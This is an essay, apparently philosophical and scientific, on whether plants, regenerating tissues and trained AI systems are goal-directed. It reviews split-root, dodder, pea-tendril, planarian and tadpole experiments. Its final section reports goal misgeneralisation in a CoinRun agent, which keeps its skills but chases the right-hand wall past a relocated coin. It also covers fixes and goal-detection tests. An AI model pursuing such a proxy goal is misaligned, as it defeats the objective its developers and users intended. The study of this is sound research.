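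A plant must also divide its growth between organs. Leaves supply sugar and roots supply water and minerals, and a plant short of nitrogen typically puts a larger share of its growth into roots. Chemical signals that travel the length of the plant help to control this. In thale cress, a standard laboratory plant, roots short of nitrogen release small peptides that travel up to the shoot. The shoot responds by sending small proteins down to the roots, where they increase nitrate uptake, but only in roots that have nitrate around them. A root in nitrate-rich soil therefore takes up more when other roots are short of nitrogen.

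Researchers often study allocation by splitting a seedling's roots between two containers and treating each half differently. *Exodermis and Endodermis Respond to Nutrient Deficiency in Nutrient-Specific and Localized Manner* describes experiments that deprived half of a maize plant's roots of nitrogen, potassium or iron for ten days. The shoots grew to about the same mass as those of fully fed plants, whereas plants with no nitrogen or no potassium on either side were significantly smaller. In the nitrogen experiment, the roots branched more in the half that still had nitrogen.

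The disturbance here was the loss of supply to half the roots. Shoot growth stayed the same, and the extra branching looks like compensation. But half a root system may be enough for ten days, in which case the shoot would have grown normally without compensation. The iron experiment also showed a limit on sharing between parts. Half of each affected leaf blade turned yellow, which suggests that iron from the fed roots did not spread across the leaf.

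### Peas and uncertain supplies

In 2016, Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh split the roots of pea plants between two pots to test whether the plants respond to risk. According to Oxford University's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to 'gamble'* (2016), they first confirmed that peas grow more roots in the pot with more nutrients. They then gave both pots the same average nutrient concentration, but kept it constant in one and varied it in the other.

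Their prediction came from risk sensitivity theory, which economists and zoologists had developed for people and animals. A stranded traveller who needs $900 to get home might choose a coin toss for $1,000 or nothing over a certain $800. The $800 is worth more on average, but only the coin toss could get the traveller home. Similarly, a plant might do better with the variable pot if its average nutrient supply is too low to thrive, and with the constant pot if it is well supplied. The peas grew more roots in the variable pot when the average was below 0.01 grams per litre, and more in the constant pot when it was 0.15 or higher.

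Kacelnik did not conclude from this that plants are intelligent in the sense used for animals. He said it was unknown how the peas sense variation, or whether their physiology is specifically adapted to respond to risk.

The roots might not need to sense variation. Suppose that each root grows at a rate that depends only on the concentration *c* around it at that moment, and that the rate is c²/(1 + c²) in arbitrary units. This S-shaped curve rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. A constant concentration of 0.5 gives a growth rate of 0.2. A pot whose concentration alternates between 0 and 1 has the same average concentration but an average growth rate of 0.25, so more root grows in the variable pot. At an average concentration of 2, the preference reverses. The constant pot gives a growth rate of 0.8, while a pot that alternates between 0 and 4 gives only 0.47. In both cases,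 the roots have no information about the other pot, the average or the variance.

This is a toy model, not a measured property of peas. It shows that we cannot tell from the reversal alone whether the plant compares its options. The experimenters varied the timing of the supply while holding its average fixed, and the distribution of roots changed. This shift alone does not show that the plant kept anything about itself steady, such as its total uptake.

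Peas also seem to respond to whether conditions are improving. *The Effects of Nutrient Dynamics on Root Patch Choice* describes an experiment on 360 split-root peas grown in 15 combinations of high, average, low, rising and falling nutrient supplies. *Are plants cognitive?*, by Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, cites a review by the ecologist Ariel Novoplansky reporting that peas put more growth into roots whose supply is rising than into roots with a richer but unchanging supply. A root could do this too without any information from the other root, by comparing present conditions with recent ones, as *E. coli* does using methyl groups.

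Split-root experiments are difficult to repeat exactly because methods vary so much. *Ensuring robustness in scientific research, split-root assays as an example case* shows that even nitrate foraging experiments that all use thale cress grown on agar plates differ in nitrate concentrations, light, added sugar, duration and the parts of the roots measured.

### Dodder and the smell of a host

Dodder is a parasitic plant that can barely photosynthesise. Its seedling has no roots and only enough reserves to grow a few centimetres, so it must attach to another plant within days. As it grows, its tip sweeps in circles, a movement called circumnutation that is common among plants.

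Runyon, Mescher and De Moraes (2006), in *Volatile Chemical Cues Guide Host Location and Host Selection by Parasitic Plants*, tested whether parasitic seedlings find hosts by smell. They stood each seedling in a vial of water at the centre of a paper disc, put a target near the edge, and traced the seedling's growth over four days. The main experiments used 30 seedlings for each target. When the target was a young tomato plant, 24 of the 30 grew into the half of the disc nearest to it. Half of the 30 ended in the nearest quarter, twice as many as expected by chance. Pots of moist soil, artificial tomato plants and vials of coloured water had no such effect.

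To separate smell from light, Runyon and colleagues put tomato plants in a chamber connected to the seedlings by a black pipe with a right-angled bend, and 23 of 30 seedlings grew towards it. When they replaced the plants with a piece of rubber that released chemicals collected from tomatoes, 22 of 30 did. The results agree closely and are good evidence that airborne chemicals are enough to direct growth.

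Some of the smaller findings are weaker. Wheat attracted seedlings, but the result reached statistical significance only after the researchers added four more seedlings to the original 30. The same was true of one attractive chemical from tomato and one repellent chemical from wheat. Adding seedlings after seeing a borderline result makes a false positive more likely, unless the analysis corrects for it.

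Dodder seedlings placed between tomato and wheat strongly favoured tomato (the reported statistic corresponds to 20 of 23). They also favoured tomato chemicals over wheat chemicals when neither plant was present. Runyon and colleagues suggest that a repellent in the wheat blend offsets its attractants, though they add that the exact mixture may matter in more complicated ways. If the simpler explanation is right, a seedling need not represent the two hosts and compare them. Its tip could bend according to the combined effect of all the chemicals reaching it, much as the tumbling rate of *E. coli* depends on several chemicals through one pathway.

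Runyon and colleagues varied the target and the available cues, and the seedlings' direction of growth changed with the smell. The seedlings always steered by bending a circling tip. No target was moved after a seedling had started towards it, so the experiments showed that growth is directed but not that it gets back on course. As with bacteria and MeAsp, there is also a question of which goal to attribute to dodder. It grows towards wheat, on which it cannot survive, and towards a piece of scented rubber. This behaviour is better evidence for the goal of reaching sources of certain smells than for the goal of reaching a suitable host, although dodder's preference for tomato means that the two goals partly coincide.

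### Pea tendrils and the thickness of a pole

A climbing pea that finds no support eventually falls over. Its tendrils, thin outgrowths of the leaves, circle as they grow and coil around what they touch. Coiling after contact is a familiar local response, so the interesting question is whether anything about the support affects a tendril before they touch.

Guerra, Peressotti and colleagues (2019), in *Flexible control of movement in plants*, filmed peas growing 12 centimetres from a wooden pole, taking a frame every three minutes. The first experiment, with 25 plants, compared peas with and without a pole, and the second compared a pole 1.2 centimetres thick with one 3 centimetres thick. Tendrils moved faster towards the thin pole and spread their tips further apart before grasping it. When the researchers showed plants photographs of the two poles instead, they found no significant differences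 between the thin and thick poles.

Guerra, Bonato and colleagues (2022), in *Kinematic Evidence of Root-to-Shoot Signaling for the Coding of Support Thickness*, repeated the comparison with ten plants for each pole. The medians from both years were:

| Measure | Thin, 2019 | Thick, 2019 | Thin, 2022 | Thick, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed (mm per minute) | 12.1 | 6.7 | 14 | 12 |
| Widest spread of tips (mm) | 45.6 | 37.4 | 39 | 30 |
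| Point in the movement when top speed occurred | 83% | 45% | 81% | 67% |

All the differences went the same way again, but the difference in speed was much smaller. The statistics from both years should be treated with caution. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which suit a direction predicted in advance, but people and monkeys open their hands wider for thick objects, the opposite of what the plants did. A two-tailed test would double the p-values, raising the one for the 2019 difference in spread from 0.044 to 0.088, though the difference in top speed would remain clear. Some of the 2022 test statistics are too large for a comparison between two groups of ten plants. The analysis probably counted several measurements from each plant as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

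In 2019 the researchers could not say how a pea senses thickness, and suggested vision, airborne chemicals and echolocation as possibilities. Later experiments pointed to the roots. In 2022 they used poles whose buried part was thinner or thicker than the part above ground. When the base was thin and the top thick, the tendril tips spread to 53 millimetres, compared with 30 for a pole that was thick throughout, and the plants took about 43 hours to grasp the pole instead of 27. The mismatch between what the roots and the tendrils met changed the plants' timing and movement, but they reached the same end state, a grasp. The experiment also casts doubt on what the photographs showed in 2019, since a photograph gives the roots nothing to touch.

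Guerra, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *When two become one*, tested 52 pea plants, 13 in each of four conditions. All 13 plants with an ordinary pole moved towards it and prepared to grasp it. When the pole hung just above the soil, only 3 of 13 located it. When the pole hung on one side and a stump was buried on the other, 8 of 13 headed for the hanging part. The researchers call this "perceptual completion", a term from studies of how animals see partly hidden objects. A simpler possibility is that the shoot searches differently when the roots touch any buried object. The researchers' interpretation also depends on the difference between 3 of 13 and 8 of 13, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine.

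Wang, Guerra and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making Underlying Support-Searching in Pea Plants*, gave each of nine pea plants a thin pole and a thick pole. Eight went to the thin pole, and the ninth tried the thick one and fell. Bonato, Simonetti and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial and biological supports are different for pea plants*, found in 16 pea plants that tendrils approach a neighbouring plant differently from a wooden pole. These follow-ups all come from the University of Padua group that did the original experiment, so a repeat by another laboratory would strengthen the case considerably.

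### Deciding or responding

The philosophers Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo think that results like these justify describing plants as literally cognitive. In *Decision Making in Plants*, Lee, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2023) make the narrower case that plants make decisions. They say that an organism decides when it selects between courses of action by evaluating them using information it has collected, rather than at random. They argue that bacteria meet this standard and that plants resemble bacteria in the relevant ways. Neither has a central controller, but they do not think a decision requires one. A leech's choice between swimming and crawling, for example, emerges from 21 separate clusters of nerve cells.

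The argument depends on what "evaluating" requires. If it requires only that internal processes turn information into a response that tends to be useful, *E. coli* evaluates whenever it adjusts its tumbling rate, and so does a root that grows more where nutrients are plentiful. If it requires comparing alternatives before selecting one, the known circuit in *E. coli* does not clearly do that, so the comparison with bacteria does little to show that plants evaluate.

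The philosopher Fred Adams denies that any of this is cognition. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo quote his comparison of a plant that folds its leaves when the temperature drops to a garage door that stops when its sensor detects an obstacle. He holds that both respond to information without thinking, and that plant scientists who speak of deciding must mean something different from what people mean when they say that Anna chose water instead of beer. In *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (2019), Lincoln Taiz and seven co-authors mainly dispute plant consciousness, but they also argue that natural selection has built plants' adaptive responses into their genes, so biologists need not credit plants with minds to explain them.

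Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply that plants do much more than react to one cue at a time. They cite evidence that plants monitor more than 20 features of their surroundings, and an experiment in which the roots of thale cress turned upwards before they reached a layer of very salty gel. Velvetleaf, a weed, spreads its roots widely when it grows alone. Near a neighbour, its roots avoid the neighbour's if nutrients are evenly spread but overlap with them more if nutrients are patchy. The neighbour's effect depends on the soil, so simply adding up separate effects would not explain it. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo concede that some plant behaviour may follow simple rules, such as one in which high salt overrides gravity. The velvetleaf result would also fit a rule with two conditions, such as "if there is a neighbour and the soil is even, grow away", and a garage door could follow a rule of that kind.

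Creeping cinquefoil, a low-growing plant, is a better example of varied responses. It grew upwards when its neighbours were short enough to outgrow, enlarged its leaves under tall, dense neighbours, and sent out longer runners among tall, sparse ones. These are three ways of coping with a shortage of light, so the plant has some means-variability. But each kind of neighbour may simply trigger its own response, so it is not clear that the plant tries another response after the first has failed, as *Stentor* does.

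Natural selection also shaped animals' capacity to choose, so an evolved response can still be a decision, and appealing to selection cannot settle the dispute in the way Taiz and colleagues suggest. Adams's requirement that cognition involve representations is a better criterion. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo object that it confuses what a plant does with what explains it, and that it assumes, without argument, that theories of cognition without representations are wrong. Lee, in *What is cognitive about 'plant cognition'?*, expects a stalemate and proposes asking instead which capacities plants share with animals and how similar the mechanisms are. These questions are easier to answer, but the answers would not establish whether plants decide.

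### One plant or many tips

Lee and colleagues rely on a definition of behaviour as the internally coordinated response of a whole organism. A plant's apparent choice does not meet this definition if it is only the sum of what each tip does separately, however sophisticated the tips may be. Evidence that plants combine cues in complex ways does not show that the whole plant is coordinating its response, because a single root tip could combine the cues. Research on pea roots suggests at least some separation between responses. In *Belowground plant competition*, peas put more growth into roots when neighbouring plants were larger and denser, but the direction of root growth depended on how the nutrients were distributed, not on the neighbours' size.

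Split roots provide a direct test of whether a plant's roots influence each other. Researchers keep the conditions around one root the same and change only those around the other. If the roots in the pea experiment on risk are independent, for instance, a root with a constant nutrient supply should grow equally well whether its partner's supply is constant or variable. If its growth depends on the partner's supply, the roots influence each other. More growth in one pot than in the other is not enough to show this, since independent roots would produce that difference too.

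Even a positive result could be explained by the roots' shared sugar supply. Both depend on sugar from the same leaves, so when one grows less, more is available to the other. To show coordination in a stronger sense, researchers would need to identify a signal that passes between the roots, block it without reducing the sugar supply, and find that the adjustment disappears.

The evidence for nitrogen comes closest to this. The peptides from starved roots and the proteins that the shoot returns are signals of the right kind. *B‐GATA factors are required for nitrogen‐responsive growth in Physcomitrium patens* adds a genetic test. Ordinary plants with nitrogen on only one side lengthened their side roots more on that side, while a mutant lacking a set of regulatory genes largely lost this response. Those genes might act within each root, so the mutant alone does not prove that a signal travels.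 But the mutant and the peptides together make the response to patchy nitrogen a good case of whole-plant goal-directedness. The response also meets Nagel's requirement that changes in some parts bring about compensating changes in others.

A dodder seedling has one growing tip, so its growth towards a host needs no such coordination. The risk experiment on peas can still be read either way. Pea tendrils would be a striking case of coordination if the effect of the buried pole holds up, because the roots would be affecting how organs well above the soil move. Some researchers go much further, and *Can Plants Move Like Animals?* raises the possibility that peas act intentionally. How a pea comes to grasp a pole with one leaf rather than another is a more basic question, and *Ascent and Attachment in Pea Plants* describes it as unsolved. Signals between leaves may determine which one grasps,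 or it may just be the leaf whose tendrils are ready when the shoot comes within reach.

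## How regenerating tissues return to a body plan

Planarians regrow lost parts and then stop growing. Experimenters have cut these flatworms in almost every conceivable way, and according to *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* most of the cuts led to a complete worm. The end state is a shape, whereas for bacteria and roots it was a place or a supply. A very large group of cells reaches that shape together, though no single cell is big enough to have it.

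The biologist Michael Levin holds that the cells of a regenerating tissue collectively pursue the body's shape as a goal. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, Levin (2019) points out that an axolotl, a kind of salamander, can regrow a limb wherever the cut falls, and that growth stops when the limb is complete. He compares this to the way a body regulates its temperature. On his account, the tissue has a target anatomy as its set point. The cells compare the current anatomy with this target, act to reduce the difference, and stop when none is left. Limb length is not a property of any single cell, so Levin assigns the set point to the group.

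Levin claims that tissues return to a particular form from many starting points and after many kinds of disturbance. He also claims that they contain some record of that form and correct themselves against it. Goal-directedness in the broad sense requires only that a tissue return to the form, so a tissue could qualify without such a record.

### Voltage patterns as a possible record

In *E. coli*, known enzymes set the resting level that integral feedback restores. Levin proposes that a pattern of electrical voltage plays the corresponding role in a body. Every cell keeps a voltage across its membrane by pumping ions (charged atoms) and letting some leak back through channels. A cell is depolarised when its inside is less negative than usual, and hyperpolarised when it is more negative. Channels called gap junctions let ions pass directly between neighbouring cells, so joined cells can settle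 at a similar voltage. Different regions of a tissue can then hold different voltages for much longer than a nerve impulse lasts.

Slow changes in voltage affect whether cells divide, specialise, migrate or die, as *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories* describes. They also change which genes the cells express. In Levin's proposal, gap junctions help to determine the voltage pattern, the pattern influences gene expression, and gene expression directs how the anatomy is built. If the pattern outlasts an injury, it could guide what the remaining cells rebuild.

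### Tadpoles with misplaced faces

Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012), in *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, disturbed the development of *Xenopus laevis* frog embryos by interfering with a pump that moves hydrogen ions out of cells. Many of the tadpoles had misshapen faces. The researchers measured the positions of facial features as the tadpoles grew and found that some defects became more normal before metamorphosis. In Levin's summary, eyes, jaws and other structures moved along unnatural paths and stopped when they had formed a largely normal face.

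This is good evidence of persistence, since the face recovered from a disturbance, and of plasticity, since the organs started from abnormal positions. It is weaker evidence of means-variability because, although the paths were new, the cells may have used the same processes of growth and movement as in any tadpole. Even untreated tadpoles become more alike in their facial cartilage before metamorphosis, so ordinary growth may account for some of the correction.

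The correction also has limits. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, exposed embryos to thioridazine or ivermectin and then moved them to a drug-free solution. When the tadpoles began to feed, both groups had abnormal mouth angles. A few developmental stages later, the thioridazine group's mouth angles were comparable to those of untreated tadpoles, although two cartilages of the lower jaw still differed from normal. The ivermectin group had got worse, and their eyes, which started with a normal shape, became abnormal as they grew. Jones and colleagues used a fairly lenient standard, counting a feature as corrected when it no longer differed significantly from the controls, but the contrast between the two drugs is clear.

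Ivermectin could have damaged the machinery that repairs a face, or it could have altered the target. Ivermectin opens chloride channels, and *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that it produces two-headed flatworms when the surrounding chloride level makes their cells depolarise, which is some reason to take the second possibility seriously. But if every successful return counts as evidence of a target and every failure as evidence of an altered one, no result could count against the theory. Researchers need a way to identify the target without relying on what the tissue builds.

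### Flatworms that keep regrowing two heads

In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) cut the heads and tails off genetically identical planarian worms and kept the middle pieces in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions, for the first three days of regrowth. They then moved the pieces to plain water and examined them three weeks after the cut. Of nearly 600 pieces, 25% had grown a head at each end, 72% had become normal-looking worms, and the rest had no eyes and no definite shape.

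Octanol washes out of the worms within a day, but its effect lasted. The researchers cut both heads off 100 of the two-headed worms and left the middles in plain water, and all 100 grew two heads again. Further cuts over several months gave the same result.

Octanol had affected some of the worms that looked normal, though researchers would usually assume that such worms had escaped the drug's effect. Durant and colleagues cut them again in plain water, some eight weeks after the first operation, and 23% of 155 grew two heads. Pieces of this size from untreated worms never do so. A second dose of octanol made little difference, with 24.5% of 439 growing two heads. The two-headed worms never went back to one head on their own. If a quarter of the one-headed worms grow two heads after every cut, about 42% would still have one head after three cuts, and about 24% after five.

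The normal-looking worms therefore differed from untreated worms in some way that their anatomy did not show. Tests for genes active in heads and tails and a count of dividing stem cells showed no difference, though most of these tests used only 5 to 13 worms. A voltage-sensitive dye did show one. Untreated worms are relatively depolarised at the head end, and treated worms that went on to grow two heads also had a depolarised region near the tail before they were recut.

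To test whether voltage affected the outcome, Durant and colleagues recut two-headed worms and treated them with SCH-28080, a drug that blocks an ion pump and hyperpolarises planarian tissue. Of the 102 treated worms, 34% grew back with a single head and kept regrowing one through at least four more rounds of cutting. All the untreated controls stayed two-headed. The drug also reduced the share of normal-looking worms that grew two heads to 1% (of 100 worms).

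These results show that the end state can be changed without changing the genes. Before the treatment, worms reliably regenerated into a one-headed form, and afterwards two-headed worms just as reliably regenerated into a two-headed form. The drug experiment is good evidence that voltage helps determine which form regrows. The dye measurements support a weaker conclusion because they focused on worms that later grew two heads, so they do not show that the treated worms that regrew normally lacked the extra depolarised region. The dye also reveals only the outermost layers of cells.

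Deer may provide an older example of a rewritten end state. According to *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, deer farmers have long known that a wound to an antler can lead to an extra branch at the same place in later years, although the wounded antler has fallen off in the meantime. The location of the wound must therefore be preserved outside the antler, probably in the scalp from which the next one grows.

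### Kidney tubules made from larger cells

Newts usually have two sets of chromosomes in each cell, but some hatch with one, three or five. Cell volume increases roughly in proportion to the number of sets, so a cell with five sets has about two and a half times the normal volume. Fankhauser (1945), in *Maintenance of Normal Structure in Heteroploid Salamander Larvae*, compared tubules of the early kidney in larvae with one, two and five sets. The tubules had about the same width and wall thickness in all three groups, but each tubule in the larvae with five sets contained fewer, much flatter cells.

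If a cell with two and a half times the normal volume keeps the same thickness and spreads equally in both directions, it becomes about 1.6 times as wide, so a ring of ten normal cells would need only about six of the larger ones. The adjustment was sometimes imperfect. In young larvae with five sets of chromosomes, the retina was thinner than normal, and larvae with one set usually made up only partly for their smaller cells. But Fankhauser reasonably concluded that some mechanism controls both the number and the shape of the cells and tends to produce a normal result.

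This experiment shows the same end reached from different building materials. It shows little about persistence because, unlike the flatworm experiments, it did not disturb a finished structure and watch it recover. Levin makes the stronger claim that a tubule, which normally forms through communication among about ten cells, can also form when a single, greatly enlarged cell bends around itself. That would be a clear case of means-variability, because the tissue would be switching to a different mechanism. Fankhauser's 1945 paper describes tubules with fewer and flatter cells, but none made from a single bent cell. On that evidence, the tissue adjusts one way of building a tubule to suit the cells it has. This is less means-variability than *Stentor* shows when it stops bending away and contracts into its tube.

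### A self defined by its goals

Levin uses cases like these to propose that a self is defined by the goals it can pursue. He suggests that it extends as far in space and time as the events it can measure, model and try to affect. He calls this region its cognitive light cone, after the region of space and time that a flash of light can reach. A bacterium's would be tiny, since it steers by comparing the chemical concentrations it has met over the last few seconds. The cells that rebuild a limb would together have a much larger one, because their goal is a whole limb and takes weeks to reach.

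On this view, a self can grow or shrink. Levin proposes that cells became parts of larger selves by exchanging signals, including electrical ones, and so came to pursue goals that no single cell could. He treats cancer as the reverse, in which cells stop helping to build and maintain the body. He intends the definition to cover artificial agents as well as living ones, and he makes almost no claims about consciousness.

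Levin argues that a region of cells can decide as a unit, and he cites evidence from frog embryos. In a normal embryo, tissue on each side of the midline switches on genes specific to that side. Certain experimental treatments randomize which side's genes a region switches on, but all the cells in the region still switch on the same ones, so the tissue is never a speckled mixture of left and right.

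The cells are coordinated, but coordination doesn't require a goal. Pendulum clocks hanging on the same beam can fall into step because each slightly disturbs the others, yet nobody thinks they share a goal. Levin's definition measures how large a system's goals are, so we first need some other reason to think it has any. He judges goal-based descriptions by whether they improve prediction and control. Describing flatworms this way passes that test to some extent, because the voltage account correctly suggested a drug that would restore a single head.

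### Measuring the efficiency of a search

Size is one way to compare goals. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a measure of how efficiently a system reaches them. They first describe a "problem space", which consists of the states a system could be in, the moves it can make, the moves that are physically impossible, a way of ranking states as better or worse, and how far ahead the system's activity extends. They then define search efficiency as

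K = log₁₀(τ_blind/τ_agent).

Here τ_agent is the average time or energy the system uses to reach its goal, and τ_blind is the average used by something that moves at random through the same space. A system that does no better than chance has a *K* of 0, and each additional point means it is ten times more efficient.

Their main example comes from a 2019 experiment by Emmons-Bell and colleagues, who kept planarians in barium chloride, which blocks some ion channels. About 83% of the worms lost their heads within three days. By day 37 the worms had grown new heads that tolerated the barium, but they lost this tolerance after a month in fresh water. About 2,700 gene transcripts, roughly 2% of the total, were expressed at different levels in the new heads than in normal ones. This is better evidence of means-variability than the kidney tubules provide, because the tissue reached the usual anatomy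 with a different pattern of gene activity when the usual pattern no longer worked.

To calculate *K*, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change in ten of those 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. They imagine 100,000 stem cells that each try one combination every 30 hours. Trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so *K* is about 21.

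This figure depends heavily on the assumption that ten genes have to change. The table shows the result for other numbers of genes, with everything else unchanged.

| Genes that must change | Combinations | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 × 10⁶ | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10⁹ | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 8.6 |
| 10 | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 21.3 |
| 20 | 1.6 × 10⁵⁰ | 43.7 |

The worm takes 37 days in every row. It does barely better than blind trial and error if two genes are enough, but its advantage is enormous if 20 are necessary. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their estimate conservative because it counts only genes the worms changed. But the experiment does not establish how many of the 2,700 changes were necessary, and many could be side effects. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If one in a million combinations worked, *K* would fall by about 6.

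Their other example has a firmer baseline, because the problem space is ordinary distance and experimenters can measure random movement directly. A *Dictyostelium* amoeba takes about 100 seconds to crawl 100 micrometres towards the source of a chemical signal. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate, from measurements of how amoebae wander without a signal, that a random crawl over the same distance would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, which gives a *K* of about 2.2. A different standard formula for random movement lowers *K* only to about 1.9.

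Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that *K* is only as reliable as its random baseline, but argue that researchers who use it must at least state their assumptions. This is an advantage, but it does not make the amoeba's 2 and the flatworm's 21 comparable, since the gap could come mostly from how the two spaces were defined. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl would also score well above 0, so a high *K* is not specific to living things. *K* also doesn't show whether the worm discovered a solution in those 37 days or natural selection had already provided the response. Barium is probably unfamiliar to planarians, but disturbances to their cells' voltage may not be.

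### Form without a stored target

Local signals may be enough to explain why tissues return to a normal form. On this rival account, each cell responds to the chemicals, voltages and forces around it, and its response changes the conditions around its neighbours. These interactions settle into a stable arrangement, which we recognise as a complete worm, and growth stops because the signals balance. No part of the worm contains a description of the finished anatomy or compares the current shape with one.

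A very simple equation shows how such a system could produce a lasting change. Let *x* describe the rear end of a worm, with −1 for a tail and 1 for a head, and suppose that

dx/dt = x − x³.

Left alone, *x* stays at −1. If a small disturbance moves it to −0.2, it returns to −1. If a larger one moves it to 0.2, it continues to 1 and stays there after the disturbance ends. A brief treatment has then permanently replaced a tail with a head, although the equation contains no description of either.

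Durant and colleagues' own model of their results is partly of this kind. They suppose that a signal normally travels from the front of the worm to the back and favours a tail at the rear wound. The signal depends on gap junctions, so octanol interrupts it. The processes that build heads and tails then compete, and the outcome is random. Worms that happen to grow a tail still have the wrong voltage there, which keeps the signal from being restored, so the same competition follows the next cut. The model reproduces the observed proportions of one-headed and two-headed worms.

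Durant and colleagues call the signal a "pattern memory", so they do not present the model as a rival to Levin's view. However, the model does not support everything he and Chis-Ciure say about the flatworms. They describe the voltage pattern as a representation of how many heads the worm should grow if injured. In the model, the treated worms have lost an influence that used to guarantee one head, but they have no record of a two-headed body. This explains why about three-quarters of them still grow just one head.

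On both accounts, the flatworm is goal-directed in the broad sense. Levin says the goals he describes can be modelled as attractors, states towards which a system tends to move from other states nearby. The values −1 and 1 in the equation above are also attractors. The dispute is about whether an inner state represents the end and guides the tissue towards it, as Okasha would require for goal-directedness to be a real kind.

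Researchers could test this by measuring the voltage of treated, normal-looking flatworms, predicting which will grow two heads, and only then cutting them. Accurate predictions would suggest that the voltage pattern records a particular number of heads. The existing evidence is against this. Durant and colleagues found that neighbouring pieces of tissue could have different outcomes after the same treatment, and concluded that each piece's fate is independent of the others. If so, the treated worm's voltage pattern seems to set the odds of a second head rather than the number of heads.

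In tadpoles, a researcher could run a different test by moving an eye together with a large block of the tissue around it, so that the eye's immediate surroundings stayed normal but its position in the face was wrong. If only short-range signals matter, the eye should stay where it is within the block. If the tissue corrects itself against a target for the whole face, the block should move or the eye should leave it. Long-range signals could also cause movement, so seeing movement would rule out only the explanation that relies on short-range signals alone.

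A detailed record of anatomy should be editable in many ways, including into forms no animal has ever had, whereas a system with a few stable states should end up in one of them whatever the treatment. So far, flatworms look more like a system with a few stable states. Very different treatments, including drugs that act on gap junctions and others that act on nerve signals, all lead to two heads. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, octanol caused one species of flatworm to regrow heads shaped like those of three other known species, and a computer model of interacting cells reproduced the change in shape. Deer antlers may be an exception, because the extra branch can appear wherever the wound was. If controlled experiments confirmed the farmers' observations and showed that tissue the wound never touched preserves the location, the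 case for a detailed, editable record would be much stronger than it is for flatworms.

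## How trained AI systems fare on the same criteria

Experimenters can test a trained AI system much more freely than they can a flatworm. They can copy it exactly, run it repeatedly from the same starting point, and change one thing about its surroundings while keeping everything else the same. This makes it fairly easy to check whether the system gets back on course after a disturbance, but it is harder to find out what outcome it is heading toward.

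The AI systems discussed here are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until its behaviour scores well on some measure. The result is a policy, a mapping from inputs to actions.

### A game policy and a moved coin

In CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play it from the pixels on the screen. The networks received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The coin always stood at the far right, next to a wall. A program generated a large variety of levels, so the networks could not do well by memorising one sequence of moves.

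The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies, cleared obstacles and reached the end of unfamiliar levels, but it generally ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to reach something other than what training rewarded.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later replicated the failure and found a way to prevent it. When an agent was trained on levels where the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth, it learned to find coins throughout a level. Langosco and colleagues had similar success when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels.

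An agent that has learned only to move right will still collect many coins, because the coin often lies on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may show only that it had learned to avoid monsters and lava, not that it was searching for the coin.

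Lee and McShea's measure of persistence, *P*, gives equally misleading results if the researcher assumes the wrong goal. Suppose that an agent makes 20 moves, 19 of them to the right, and that the coin is always to its left. A random player would get closer to either the coin or the right-hand wall half the time. Only one move in 20 brings the agent closer to the coin, so for the coin

P = (0.05 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −0.9.

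For the wall, 19 moves in 20 count as progress, and *P* is +0.9. The agent's behaviour is the same in both calculations. If the coin had been to the right, as it was in training, *P* would have been +0.9 for both the coin and the wall, so no amount of data from the training levels could show which goal the agent had learned.

The wall may not be the goal either. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. If an agent makes 12 moves up to such a wall and 8 beyond it, all to the right, its *P* is 0.2 for the wall and 1 for going right. The critic, a second network that estimated expected reward during training, had a different bias. It gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was there.

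*E. coli* also swims towards chemicals it cannot metabolise. In both cases, a cue guides behaviour even where it no longer comes with the benefit that shaped that behaviour. Langosco and colleagues make a similar comparison with people, who pursue food and love more than they pursue having as many descendants as possible. If the bacterium's goal is the attractant and not food, the agent's goal is the right-hand side and not the coin. Someone who says that the agent is really after the coin, because training rewarded reaching it, should also say that the bacterium is really after food, or even offspring.

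The CoinRun agent has a fair amount of plasticity, because it reaches the end of many different levels. It has less means-variability, because it has no other method to try when it gets stuck. A picture in the 2023 work shows an agent stuck jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin visible behind it.

Langosco and colleagues also used a test that does not fix the goal in advance. It compares how probable a system's path through a simple grid would be if the system were heading for some particular square with how probable it would be if the system were following a policy with no goal. In effect, the test detects plasticity. It put the probability of being goal-directed at 0.9999 for a policy that went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and at about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when started elsewhere.

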